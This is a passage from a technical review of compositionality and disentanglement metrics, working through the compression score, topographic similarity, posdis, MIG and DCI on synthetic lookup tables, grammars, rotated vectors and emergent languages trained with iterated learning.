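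As vocabulary size V varies, the noise-free score is proportional to log₂ V / V, apart from a few bits. This ratio is largest at V = 3, where the score is 244, compared with 231 at V = 2 and 32 at V = 100. This matches the reported early peak. However, the noise-free formula doesn't support Elmoznino and colleagues' description of a vocabulary as too small or too large *relative to sentence length*, because sentence length only multiplies the ratio by a constant. The score peaks at a vocabulary of three words whether sentences have one word or 64.

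### Where topographic similarity gets its slope

Elmoznino and colleagues use Pearson's correlation but don't name the two distance functions in their account of the synthetic experiments. If the distance is Hamming for sentences and squared Euclidean (the sum of squared differences) for vectors, the correlation has a simple approximation.

Take two random sentences. At each position, their words differ with probability p = 1 − 1/V. If they do, the Hamming distance goes up by 1 and the vector distance goes up by g, the squared distance between the two word vectors. If they don't, neither distance changes. The value of g depends on which two words are involved, so write ḡ for its mean over pairs of different words and s² for its variance. For each position,

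- the covariance of the two contributions is p(1 − p)ḡ,
- the variance of the Hamming contribution is p(1 − p), and
- the variance of the vector contribution is p(1 − p)ḡ² + ps².

All three are multiplied by M when the positions are added up, so M cancels in the correlation. With 1 − p = 1/V, this leaves

$$\text{topographic similarity} = \left(1 + \frac{V s^2}{\bar g^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

For two vectors of D/M independent standard normal numbers, the squared distance has a mean of 2D/M and a variance of 8D/M. The ratio s²/ḡ² is then 2M/D, and

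$$\text{topographic similarity} \approx \left(1 + \frac{2VM}{D}\right)^{-1/2}$$

In the default case, 2VM/D is 5 and the formula gives a correlation of about 0.41. Increasing M or V lowers the correlation and increasing D raises it, which matches every direction that Elmoznino and colleagues report for length, vocabulary and dimensionality.

The approximation is less accurate for very small vocabularies. Two pairs of words often share a word, which makes their distances more alike and multiplies the expected variance within one table by (V − 2)/(V − 1). For ten words, this correction raises the correlation only from 0.41 to about 0.43. With two words, there is only one pair of different words and so only one value of g. The vector distance is then exactly proportional to the Hamming distance, and the correlation is 1 (apart from a negligible effect of noise), whereas the approximation gives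 0.71. This probably explains why Elmoznino and colleagues found the highest topographic similarity at the smallest vocabulary. They give that vocabulary as one word, but then all sentences would be identical and the correlation would be undefined.

Using the ordinary Euclidean distance would change the values but shouldn't change the directions. For long sentences, the distances lie fairly close to their average, and the square root is nearly linear over a narrow range.

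The derivation also shows that topographic similarity falls below 1 in these sweeps only because some random word vectors happen to lie closer together than others, while the Hamming distance treats every change of word as equal. If all the word vectors were equally far apart, s² would be 0 and the score would be 1 for every length, vocabulary size and dimensionality. Longer sentences leave fewer dimensions for each word, so chance has more influence on the distances between word vectors. Adding dimensions reduces that influence because the chance differences average out. With a large vocabulary, most pairs of random sentences differ at almost every position, so the Hamming distance hardly varies and the uneven spacing of the word vectors dominates.

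None of this depends much on how the words combine. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest that topographic similarity is a reasonable heuristic because simple semantics tend to preserve the structure of their inputs. Here the semantics are about as simple as they can be, yet most of the variation in distance is lost because the word vectors are random.

### What a disentanglement score would add

Elmoznino and colleagues didn't compute a disentanglement score, but its values in the lookup-table experiment follow from how the representations were built. The calculation treats the word at each sentence position as a factor and the block of D/M numbers that it controls as one unit. It then uses the posdis formula, with blocks in place of message positions and words in place of attributes, and leaves out the noise.

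When q = 1, a block reveals its own word and carries no information about any other. The gap in information equals the entropy of the block, and the score is 1. Changing the sentence length, vocabulary or dimensionality doesn't alter this, so the score stays at its maximum throughout all three sweeps. (There are small exceptions where each word controls a single number, since two words may then draw the same value. With one-word sentences, there is no second factor to compare.)

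At q = 2, two words jointly determine each block. Each block carries the same amount of information about both words, so the gap is 0 and the score drops from 1 to 0 in one step. C(Z) without noise falls less sharply, from 154 to 8.6, and topographic similarity falls from 0.41 to about 0.08.

The mutual information gap (MIG) depends on how the numbers are grouped into blocks. At q = 2, if each block still has four numbers, two blocks carry each word and the MIG is 0. If the blocks are merged into blocks of eight, one block carries each word and the MIG returns to 1, although every block still mixes two words. The MIG is also 0 if each number is treated as its own dimension, even in the default case, because four numbers are equally informative about each word.

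| Setting changed | C(Z) without noise | C(Z) with the stated noise | Topographic similarity (approximation) | Block-level posdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, 1 to 64 | 1.6 to 2,447 | 1.02 to 2.64 | 0.87 to 0.22 | 1 throughout |
| Vocabulary, 10 to 100 | 154 to 32 | 1.41 to 1.80 | 0.41 to 0.14 | 1 throughout |
| Dimensionality, 16 to 160 | 613 to 62 | 2.64 to 1.16 | 0.22 to 0.58 | 1 throughout |
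| Chunk size, 1 to 4 | 154 to 1.04 | 1.41 to 1.03 | 0.41 to under 0.01 | 1 to 0 |

The other two scores disagree on how length and dimensionality affect compositionality, and block-level posdis can't help decide between them because it ranks all those representations equally. The score should fall as chunk size increases under all three families of metrics.

### The effect of noise

The noise is small, with a standard deviation of 0.01 compared with 1 for the word vectors. But a compressor has to record all 64,000 errors in the default data set. At 2.02 bits each, they take 129,513 bits, about 370 times as many as the table. Including them lowers the default score from 154 to 1.41.

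Noise also reverses the order for vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 10 scores 154 and a vocabulary of 100 scores 32 without noise, but they score 1.41 and 1.80 with it. The larger vocabulary's table is 3,129 bits longer, which is small compared with the noise, while the sentence bits double. With noise, the score rises throughout the range from 2 to 100 words and peaks at about 675.

This contradicts the sharp rise and steady fall that Elmoznino and colleagues describe. For a vocabulary of 10 to outscore one of 100, encoding all the errors would have to take less than about 2,780 bits, or 0.04 bits per number. The published formula therefore can't have produced the curve they describe with the published settings.

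One possible explanation is that the experiment ran without noise, which the generator allows. Another is that the standard deviation was 0.01 *grid steps*, not 0.01 in the units of the vectors. Almost every error would then be 0, and the errors would take only about 100 bits in total to encode. Vocabularies of 10 and 100 would score about 120 and 31, with a peak at five words, which fits the description well. This is only a guess, but Elmoznino and colleagues have released their code, so it should be easy to check.

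With noise, the score still changes in the same direction in each of the other three sweeps, but the reason changes for one of them. Elmoznino and colleagues say the score falls as dimensionality increases because only the table grows. With the stated noise, the table grows from 87 bits to 869, but the error bits also grow, from 32,378 to 323,782, so almost all of the fall comes from the noise. Noise also makes the effect of chunk size much weaker at first. Going from q = 1 to q = 2 lowers the score only from 1.41 to 1.39, even though the table becomes 20 times as long.

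More data makes this worse. The sentence bits and the noise bits both grow in proportion to the number of samples, but the table stays the same size, so its share of the total shrinks towards zero. As N grows, the score approaches

$$C(Z) \to 1 + \frac{M\log_2 V}{2.02\,D}$$

The chunk size doesn't appear in this limit. With a million samples, the default representation scores 1.410 and one with q = 4 scores 1.406, although the first needs a table of 40 numbers and the second needs one of 160,000. The score has become a ratio of information in the sentences to noise in the vectors, and it is almost unaffected by the simplicity of the semantics, which the definition is meant to reward.

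Leaving out the noise causes a different problem, because C(Z) − 1 is then roughly proportional to the number of samples. One-word sentences, which Elmoznino and colleagues use as their example of something nobody would call compositional, score 1.6 with 1,000 samples but about 61 with 100,000. As with the codes for 49 meanings, the values mean little without the size of the data set.

The definition also has a loophole. On the grid, each error is a discrete symbol, and more than 99% of the errors are between −3 and 3 steps. Another program could therefore write each error as an extra word in the sentence, with a one-line rule that adds it to the vector. This would move the same bits from the correction term to the sentences, so the total length would be the same to within a small constant. But C(Z) would rise from 1.41 to roughly 500, because the denominator would contain little more than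 the table. The definition takes W and f from the shortest program, and here a few bits of programming detail determine which of the two programs is shorter.

The loophole arises because total description length doesn't distinguish structure from random detail. Elmoznino and Lajoie's *Defining and quantifying compositional structure* has since introduced a definition that uses tools for formalising both structure and complexity.

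### When the generator is not the shortest program

Elmoznino and colleagues say they know the terms of C(Z) exactly because they know the program that generated the data. Strictly, the definition requires the *shortest* program, which is not always the one that generated the data.

At q = 4 and with a vocabulary of 10, the table has 10,000 entries of 16 numbers each. Those 160,000 numbers take about 1.39 million bits to encode. The generated data set has 64,000 numbers, which take about 556,000 bits to list directly. The generating program is therefore more than twice as long as a direct listing of its output.

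Much of this excess comes from entries that never appear in the data. A thousand sentences contain 4,000 chunks of four words, but because some chunks repeat, they use only about 3,300 of the 10,000 entries. A program that stored only those entries would need roughly 458,000 bits for its table, and the table and sentences together would take slightly fewer bits than the plain list.

The stated sweep includes a chunk size of q = 16, where the table would need 10¹⁶ entries of 64 numbers each, more than any computer could store. The sweep must have stopped at a smaller q, used a smaller vocabulary or avoided building the full table.

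This makes little difference to the conclusion about chunk size. The formula gives 1.04 at q = 4 without noise, the plain list has no sentences and scores 1, and the program with the trimmed table scores about 1.1, all far below 154. But the values at the entangled end of the sweep aren't exact values of C(Z), and for a different generator the gap between the generating program and the shortest one could be large enough to matter.

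### The grammar experiment

A lookup table treats a sentence as a row of independent slots. To get closer to the nested structure of natural language, Elmoznino and colleagues also built representations with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for combining phrases into larger phrases. In their example, "scared" and "cats" combine into a noun phrase, which then combines with "run".

Their generator splits a vocabulary of 100 words evenly among five parts of speech (types 1 to 5). A sentence starts with a word of type 1 or 2, and each later word's type is one or two steps after the previous word's, wrapping around after type 5. A parser then arranges the sentence into a binary tree.

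Each word has a random vector of ten numbers, and each grammar rule has a random matrix. Wherever a rule combines two phrases, the program joins their vectors into one vector of 20 numbers and multiplies it by the rule's matrix to get a new vector of ten numbers. The sentence's representation is the vector at the top of the parse tree plus a little noise.

Elmoznino and colleagues varied two properties of the grammar, each from 1 to 4. Width is the number of phrase types at each level of the tree, and depth is the number of levels with their own phrase types. Above the last of these levels, the same rules apply recursively. Increasing either property adds rules. C(Z) fell as width or depth rose. They consider this correct, since English seems compositional partly because it expresses so much with few rules. Topographic similarity followed the expected trend only loosely and varied much more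 between random draws from the same grammar than C(Z) did.

The bit counts explain why C(Z) behaved so well. The generator makes a rule for every ordered pair of types at a level, which gives 25 rules for the five parts of speech and width² more for each level of depth. The default grammar, with a width of 3 and a depth of 2, therefore has 43 rules. Each rule's matrix contains 200 numbers and takes about 1,738 bits, so the rules take 74,742 bits in all. The word vectors add 8,691 bits and the noise adds 20,236. On the other side of the ratio, each word is one of 40 permitted choices, so 1,000 sentences of 16 words take 85,151 bits, and stating the language takes another 262.

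With the noise included, the default grammar scores 1.82. Raising the width from 1 to 4 lowers the score from 2.13 to 1.67, and raising the depth from 1 to 4 lowers it from 1.97 to 1.63. The rules add several times as much description length as the noise here, so the noise doesn't change the order of the scores, although it does for vocabulary in the lookup-table experiment.

Width and depth enter the formula only through the number of rules, so C(Z) had to fall. Some of those rules are also unnecessary. The lowest 25 rules combine neighbouring words, but each of the five word types can be followed by only two types, so only ten of these rules can ever apply. The other 15 add about 26,000 bits to the description of the semantics, and a shorter program would leave them out. Removing them would raise every score but wouldn't change the trend.

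The erratic behaviour of topographic similarity probably has a simple cause too, at least if the sentence distance is the Hamming distance. With 100 words and 16 positions, about four in five pairs of sentences have no word in common at any position, so their distance is 16. This leaves very little variation in sentence distance to correlate with the distances between vectors, which depend on products of random matrices that change with every seed.

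Disentanglement scores would be of little help with these grammars. Every number in the final vector mixes all 16 words, so no number carries much information about any one of them. A score that compares single numbers with single words would therefore be close to 0 for every width and depth. For lookup tables with q = 1, the same kind of score is near its maximum. In both experiments, C(Z) still distinguishes representations that would get nearly the same disentanglement score.

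### Intuition as the judge

Neither experiment compares the scores with an independent measure of compositionality. For each sweep, Elmoznino and colleagues state which way compositionality should change, then check which score changes that way. A sceptic could object that the same people chose the definition, the generator and the expected results.

They describe the synthetic experiments as a check of the definition against intuition, not as a test of how well anyone can estimate C(Z) in practice. They also argue that a formal definition of an informal idea should ultimately be judged by whether it agrees with our intuitions, extends them usefully and is quantitatively consistent. Starting with intuition seems necessary, since a definition that gave idioms a high compositionality score would be a poor one.

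Still, the experiments are a weaker test than they appear from the plots, because the directions of the trends follow from algebra once the generator and the formula are fixed. The ten seeds add little, because they change only which random numbers fill the table and the noise. In the default case without noise, they would change the number of bits needed to encode the table by about 2%. Because the terms are calculated from a known program, the agreement is not evidence that an estimated score, such as one based on prequential coding, would behave the same way.

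The intuitions are also open to dispute. If a code is compositional when each word makes its own fixed contribution, then every lookup table with q = 1 is equally compositional, whatever its length, vocabulary or dimensionality, and block-level posdis scores them all equally. Elmoznino and colleagues instead include expressive power in the concept, and want a score that rises when more of that power comes from combining parts. Both are reasonable uses of the word, and the sweeps give no grounds for choosing between them.

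A less subjective standard would be the number of examples a learner needs before it can interpret new sentences. Suppose the learner already knows that sentences are divided into chunks of q words and that each chunk has its own vector. Without noise, it only has to see every chunk once. With V equally likely words and q = 1, seeing them all takes on average V(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/V) words, which is 29 for a vocabulary of 10 and 519 for a vocabulary of 100.

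One-word sentences would therefore require 29 examples on average, 16-word sentences two or three, and a single 64-word sentence would usually be enough. This supports C(Z) over topographic similarity on sentence length. A vocabulary of 100 would need about 32 sentences of 16 words, so the noise-free C(Z) and topographic similarity correctly rank it below a vocabulary of 10, while C(Z) with the stated noise does not. Entanglement increases the number of sentences needed by far the most, to about 65 for q = 2 and 24,000 for q = 4. Dimensionality makes no difference, because a learner that has seen a word once knows its whole vector, however long it is. By this standard, only the disentanglement score behaves correctly, staying flat as dimensionality changes while the other scores rise or fall.

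## Rotated and rescaled vector representations

The sweeps over lookup tables and grammars changed the information in the vectors. Rotating the vectors or stretching some of their dimensions changes only how the numbers encode that information. A rotation can eliminate a disentanglement score without affecting topographic similarity, and a stretch can eliminate topographic similarity without affecting disentanglement. Description length hardly changes in either case. The figures for both examples follow from the definitions and are not published results.

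### A 45-degree rotation

If the two dimensions of a representation are independent factors x and y, each with a standard normal distribution, rotating it by 45 degrees gives the new dimensions (x − y)/√2 and (x + y)/√2. These are the difference and the sum of the factors, divided by √2. The modular code for 49 meanings also uses the difference and the sum, but takes their remainders.

Rotation preserves Euclidean distances, so if the sentences are the factor values and both distances are Euclidean, topographic similarity is 1 before and after rotation. With city-block distance (the sum of the absolute differences) for both, rotation would lower it from 1 to 0.92. The choice of distance also mattered for the modular code, which scored poorly because Hamming distance measures only whether two symbols differ, not by how much.

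The mutual information gap (MIG) falls from 1 to 0 because each new dimension has a correlation of 1/√2 with each factor. For normal variables with correlation ρ, mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is 0.5 bits for all four pairs of dimension and factor, so both dimensions are equally informative about each factor. Even small rotations have a large effect. At an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the gap is log₂ cot θ bits, which MIG divides by the factor's entropy. If the values are rounded to the nearest 0.01, each factor has an entropy of 8.69 bits, and the MIG is about 0.67 after a rotation of one degree and 0.29 after ten. Wider bins make the score less sensitive to small angles, but it still reaches 0 at 45 degrees.

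To calculate the description length, we can treat the rounded factor values as the sentences. The semantics then needs one more parameter, the rotation angle. About 20 bits specify this angle precisely enough that, on average, fewer than one of the 2,000 numbers in 1,000 two-dimensional vectors is wrong. Listing those numbers directly would take about 17,400 bits. In ten dimensions, a rotation has 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 angles, which take roughly 1,000 bits in total, compared with about 87,000 bits for listing 1,000 vectors directly.

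The compression score C(Z) uses whichever sentences best compress the representation, so the program doesn't need to include the rotation angle. A cloud of independent, identically distributed normal values has the same shape after any rotation, so using the original axes doesn't make the program shorter. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove more generally that for any set of independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations mix every factor into every dimension and leave the distribution unchanged. No method that uses only the data can distinguish the mixed version from the original, so a disentanglement score needs labelled factors.

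Some distributions do have axes that can be identified from the data. If x and y were uniform, the points would fill a square, and a program that encoded the rotated square one coordinate at a time would waste 0.44 bits per point. Storing a 20-bit angle removes this waste and shortens the total description once there are more than about 45 points. Misalignment therefore adds a fixed number of bits to a description, however many data points there are, whereas a disentanglement score can fall to zero because it compares single dimensions with single factors.

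### A tenfold stretch

In the second example, each of the 49 meanings (a, b) is represented by 14 numbers. The first seven are all 0 except for a 1 that marks the value of a, and the other seven mark b in the same way (these are called one-hot blocks). The sentences are those of the positional code. We then multiply the first block by 10.

| Pairs of meanings | Number of pairs | Hamming distance | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
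|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differ only in b | 147 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Differ only in a | 147 | 1 | 2 | 200 |
| Differ in both | 882 | 2 | 4 | 202 |

Pearson's correlation between the Hamming and squared distances falls from 1 to 0.66 because changes in a and b affect the Hamming distance equally, but a change in b now adds very little to the distance between vectors. Ordinary Euclidean distance also gives 0.66. A twofold stretch lowers the squared-distance correlation to 0.82, and an infinite one would lower it only to √(3/7), or 0.65. Spearman's correlation falls only to 0.99, because pairs that differ in both attributes are still the farthest apart and the stretch only breaks ties among the other pairs.

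Disentanglement doesn't change, since multiplying by 10 loses no information. The MIG stays at 1 if each block counts as one unit, and at 0 if each number counts as its own dimension.

If the vectors have no noise, rescaling a block adds only a scale factor to the description, perhaps 10 bits for an arbitrary value. If the noise is at least as large as the rounding step, stretching the block tenfold while keeping that step at 0.01 also makes the errors ten times as large. Each data point then needs about 3.3 more bits per number, or 23 more for the block. In that case, compression scores are sensitive to scale as well, unless the rounding step is adjusted to match.

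*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) classifies scores by the transformations that should leave each one unchanged, and the same idea explains these two examples. Topographic similarity with Euclidean distance and Pearson's correlation stays the same under rotations and reflections. The MIG stays the same when the dimensions are reordered or individually rescaled. Description length barely changes under any reversible transformation that a short program can carry out, which includes all of these.

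### Is alignment worth demanding?

The MIG penalises rotation by design. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), which introduced the metric, uses the gap to enforce alignment with the axes and treats unaligned variables as a sign of entanglement.

The best reason to want alignment is that it lets people read and edit single dimensions. In the unrotated example, adding 1 to the first dimension raises x by 1 and doesn't change y. After the rotation, the same edit raises x by 0.71 and lowers y by 0.71. Removing one factor, such as a person's sex from a representation used for hiring, is much easier if that factor has its own dimension. Locatello and colleagues cite earlier studies in which disentanglement helped with fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

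However, anyone who knows the angle can undo the rotation. Without noise, ten labelled vectors are normally enough to find the linear map that recovers ten factors from a ten-dimensional representation with a mean of 0. It seems odd to give the worst possible score to a representation that can be corrected with a linear map fitted to a few labelled vectors.

As a compromise, *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (2025) estimates a direction for each factor, projects the vectors onto these directions and then calculates the MIG. If the estimates are accurate, this would restore the rotated example's score to 1. The score then measures whether the factors have separate directions, regardless of whether those directions align with the axes.

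### Counting the capacity of the readout

Another approach keeps the alignment scores but adds a measure of how hard the factors are to extract. It extends the DCI framework, which trains a probe, a small model that predicts the factors from the vector, and records how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. Disentanglement (D) is high when each dimension matters for only one factor, completeness (C) is high when each factor depends on only one dimension, and informativeness (I) is the probe's accuracy. In the rotated example, the two dimensions contribute equally to both factors, so D and C are 0 while I is 1.

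*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) adds explicitness (E) and size. It measures explicitness by training probes of increasing capacity and plotting their loss against capacity. The smaller the area between this curve and its lowest point, the higher the score. E is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and 0 if the loss falls in a straight line from a baseline to the best possible value as capacity grows.

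The scores were tested on photographs of a robot arm, each labelled with seven factors. One representation was an almost uniform linear mixture of the true labels, a more general version of the rotated example. Others came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and reconstructs the image from them, and from a β-VAE. The β-VAE puts extra weight on the penalty that limits how much information those numbers carry.

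| Representation | D | C | I | E, neural-network probe | E, random-forest probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with added noise | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Linearly mixed labels | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Pretrained image classifier | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

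The table gives D, C and I for the neural-network probe. The mixed labels have the lowest D in the table and the highest E. With a random forest, however, their E drops below that of the β-VAE and even the raw pixels. A decision tree splits on one dimension at a time, so it needs many splits to follow a diagonal boundary. Prequential code length should also depend on the learner, because one that works along the axes would need more data to predict rotated vectors.

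Explicitness (E) is the closest of these scores to description length, since both measure the complexity of a mapping, but they differ in three ways. E concerns the mapping from vectors to factors, whereas K(Z|W) concerns the mapping from sentences to vectors. E also leaves out the complexity of the simplest probe, while a description length would include the probe's weights. A linear probe on a 500-dimensional vector has 50 times as many weights per output as one on a ten-dimensional vector, so this omission probably helps to explain why autoencoders with 500 dimensions scored 0.93 and those with ten scored 0.72. Finally, E doesn't measure lost information, so the noisy labels score 0.99, while a description length includes the bits needed to encode the noise.

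Across 30 learned representations, E's correlation with average performance on 14 further tasks was 0.96 with neural-network probes and 0.88 with random forests. With neural-network probes, D and C had much weaker correlations. E's high correlations are less impressive than they look, because a score for how easily simple models recover the factors should predict performance on these tasks. Each task used a low-capacity model to predict either a random weighted sum of the factors or whether a factor was above its median.

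### Agreement among disentanglement scores

Locatello and colleagues made the largest comparison, training more than 14,000 models across six VAE variants, six regularisation strengths, 50 random seeds and eight image data sets. Most of the scores had strong rank correlations with each other on dSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, and on two of its variants, but only mild ones on the other data sets. The main exception was modularity, which measures whether each dimension depends on at most one factor.

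MIG and DCI disentanglement (D) were one of the most closely correlated pairs of metrics, which is surprising because MIG penalises spreading one factor over several dimensions, whereas D penalises putting several factors into one dimension. For each score, Locatello and colleagues separated the step that estimates how strongly each dimension relates to each factor from the step that reduces those estimates to one number. When both scores used the same estimates, their correlation decreased, so part of the original agreement came from the estimation step. One model had a MIG of 0.66 and a D of 0.77, while another that looked about equally disentangled had a MIG of 0.33 and a D of 0.94.

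The disagreement matters when choosing a model's settings. Settings chosen by one score did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 81.9% of the time when the same score was used to evaluate them on the same data set. When a different score was used for evaluation, the figure fell to 62.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

The metrics agree less on values. For a standard VAE on images of three-dimensional shapes, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports 0.77 on the FactorVAE score, 0.67 on DCI and 0.035 on MIG. The FactorVAE score tests whether a factor held fixed can be identified from the dimension that varies least. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) finds only weak agreement between DCI disentanglement and its own measures of modularity, and weak *disagreement* between DCI informativeness and its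 measures of informativeness.

Joshi and colleagues built representations with known faults instead of training them, and found that no score was reliable in every setting. When they mixed the factors linearly, D fell to nearly 0, although a linear readout still recovered every factor. But adding dimensions to a linear mixture raised D from about 0.42, with 1.5 dimensions per factor, to about 0.80 with ten. Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with one dimension and averages the correlations. It reached 0.97 for an entangled representation when the factors were highly correlated.

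Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations need fewer labels, the property closest to a short prequential code. They divided a classifier's accuracy with 100 labels by its accuracy with 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably go with a higher ratio. The clearest exception was gradient-boosted trees on one data set of three-dimensional shapes, where models with a higher MIG or D had higher ratios. Alignment should help most with trees because they split on single dimensions.

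### Disentangled and emergent-language representations compared

In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (NeurIPS 2022), Xu, Niethammer and Raffel compared the two traditions. Using dSprites and the robot-arm photographs, they trained β-VAEs, the closely related β-TCVAEs, and autoencoders that encode each image as a message in an emergent language. The messages had up to 8, 10 or 12 symbols, drawn from vocabularies of 128, 256 or 512.

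In the main experiments, the models learned without labels from 10% of the images. The other 90% contained only new combinations of familiar factor values. Xu and colleagues then froze each model, trained linear readouts on 100 to 1,000 labelled images and tested them on the new combinations. They took representations from the bottleneck (ten numbers or a message), a layer before it and a layer after it.

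Raising β, the weight of the penalty, generally raised the four disentanglement scores, including MIG and DCI, although on the robot-arm images they usually peaked at moderate β. Generalisation got worse as β rose and was usually best at β = 0, which removes the penalty. On dSprites, the disentanglement scores were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated with generalisation. For the emergent languages, the Spearman correlation between topographic similarity and generalisation was below 0.5 on both data sets. Even so, the emergent-language models generalised best, provided that the readout used the layer after the bottleneck, where a network had already decoded the message.

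Rotation invariance explains part of this result. Ridge regression, the linear readout for numerical factors, makes the same predictions however its inputs are rotated, so alignment doesn't improve its predictions. This would explain a correlation near zero, but a negative one more likely reflects the information that a strong penalty removes from the bottleneck. Rotation invariance also doesn't fully explain the missing benefit, because Xu and colleagues report consistent results with gradient-boosted trees, which are sensitive to alignment.

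The models' emergent languages also didn't take the form that gets high scores, although their messages had enough capacity for it. The seven factors of the robot-arm images have 100 values in total, so seven symbols from a vocabulary of 100 could give each factor's value in a fixed order.

Xu and colleagues computed disentanglement scores only for the VAEs and topographic similarity only for the emergent languages, so their comparison doesn't test whether the two families of metrics agree. Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023) come closer in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, where they measure both in the same agents. The agents played a communication game with 250 images of coloured shapes. The researchers applied the MIG, FactorVAE and modularity scores to the agents' visual representations, and topographic similarity, posdis and bosdis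 to their messages. The correlations between these scores and generalisation to new combinations of shape and colour were sometimes significantly positive and sometimes significantly negative, depending on when in training the measurements were taken. The researchers call the result inconclusive.

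## Emergent languages trained with and without iterated learning

The clearest published agreement between a compression score and topographic similarity comes from a communication game between neural networks. Elmoznino and colleagues trained some agents with iterated learning and some without, and both scores were higher for the iterated-learning languages.

### The game and the resets

In an object reference game, a speaker sees a target object and sends a short message. A listener reads the message and tries to pick the target from several candidates. If the listener picks correctly, both agents get a reward, and reinforcement learning makes the rewarded choices more likely in future. The objects are combinations of attribute values, such as a colour and a shape, and the symbols in the messages start out with no meaning.

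The reward doesn't favour structure, because once both agents know a code, an arbitrary one succeeds as often as a positional one. Iterated learning, an idea from research on the evolution of human language, adds pressure towards the positional code. Each generation has to learn the language from limited experience, and regular patterns survive this process more easily than arbitrary ones because learners pick them up faster.

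Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, adapted the idea to neural agents. Each generation starts with an untrained speaker and listener and has three phases:

1. **Learning.** The speaker trains briefly on objects and messages from the previous generation, and the listener then practises with this speaker.
2. **Interacting.** The two agents play the game together and both keep learning, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
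3. **Transmitting.** The speaker names objects, and its messages become the training data for the next generation.

Topographic similarity depends on how long the speaker trains in the first phase. With 100 rounds, it averaged 0.20 over the last ten of 80 generations, and the agents communicated poorly. It reached 0.94 with 2,000 rounds but only 0.84 with 8,000. While a network is learning an unstructured code, its own messages are for a time more structured than the ones it is copying. Stopping early preserves some of that extra structure, which is lost with longer training as the network learns to reproduce the old code.

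### Earlier results with topographic similarity

In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) replaced only the listener during training. They distinguish this from iterated learning because the speaker stays the same. Their game had 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes) and two-symbol messages with a vocabulary of eight. With a new listener every 6,000 training steps, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 over 300,000 steps, whereas with a single listener it fell to 0.51. Agents in both conditions succeeded about 97% of the time, but new listeners were faster to learn the languages that had developed with listener replacement.

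Replacing listeners one at a time in a population of ten had less effect, and topographic similarity stayed around 0.56. It rose to 0.59 when all ten were replaced at once.

Ren and colleagues held out eight of 64 objects from training and tested the agents on them. The agents succeeded on 85% of the new objects when both were reset and 14% when neither was. Across runs with varying amounts of training, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.93 with success on held-out objects, although other emergent codes generalise well despite low topographic similarity.

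Li and Bowling also printed two complete languages, which is enough to calculate the other scores. The posdis values and bit counts below follow from the printed codes and are not published results.

| Score | Language with resets | Language without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Topographic similarity (reported) | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Posdis | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Bits for the semantics | 25 | 29, plus one ambiguous message |

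In the language with resets, the first symbol gives the colour, and matching symbols to colours takes log₂ 8! = 15.3 bits. The second symbol gives the shape, and matching five symbols to four shapes takes another 10 bits. The language without resets reverses the positions and uses seven symbols for the four shapes, which takes 14 bits. One of its messages means both "green triangle" and "pink triangle".

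All three families of metrics rank the two languages in the same order. But neither language is close to arbitrary, since an arbitrary codebook for 32 objects would take 118 bits. Both examples are also unusually regular, because the first was an above-average result and the second was the most structured language that emerged without resets.

The reported topographic similarities have a different zero point from the ones calculated earlier for small codes. Li and Bowling found an average of 0.13 for 100 shuffled codes, where the expected value should be 0. They probably included each object's pairing with itself, for which both distances are 0. Doing so raises the expected Spearman correlation to 0.13 and also reproduces the 0.83 in the table, which would otherwise be 0.80. The averages of 0.59 and 0.51 are therefore 53% and 44% of the way from the shuffled average to a perfect score.

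Ren and colleagues also seem to have included self-pairs. Their four-object example of an unstructured code has a topographic similarity of 0.5, but without self-pairs it would be −0.5.

### The test with both scores

Elmoznino and colleagues used the code and default training settings of Ren and colleagues. Their objects had two attributes with eight values each, and messages had two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, so there were 64 objects and 64 possible messages. After training, the speaker produced 50 messages for each object, giving 3,200 object-message pairs.

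To estimate K(Z|W^L), they trained a new network to predict both attribute values from the message. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They added the data in chunks of 50 pairs and used a separate set of 400 pairs to decide when to stop each round of training. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

The languages trained with iterated learning had much shorter prequential code lengths, and therefore higher compression scores, than those trained without it. Their topographic similarity was also higher. The languages trained without iterated learning had a C^L(Z) of 1, which Elmoznino and colleagues interpret as an entirely arbitrary mapping.

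### Why the scores were likely to agree

With two independent attributes and two symbols, the obvious simple code is the positional one, in which each symbol encodes one attribute. This code also preserves the distances between meanings. Each scattered exception to it lengthens the description of the language and distorts those distances.

We can see how closely the two effects go together by starting with a positional code for the 64 objects and swapping the messages of randomly chosen pairs. These figures follow from the definitions and exclude pairs of an object with itself.

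| Code | Bits for the semantics | Average topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | 32 | 1 |
| One swap | 43 | 0.94 |
| Ten swaps | 115 | 0.47 |
| Complete shuffle | 296 | 0 |

After one swap, posdis also averages 0.94. All three families should therefore agree on languages that differ mainly in their number of exceptions. They would disagree on a code like the modular one, which is simple but doesn't preserve distances. However, the game doesn't particularly favor such a code.

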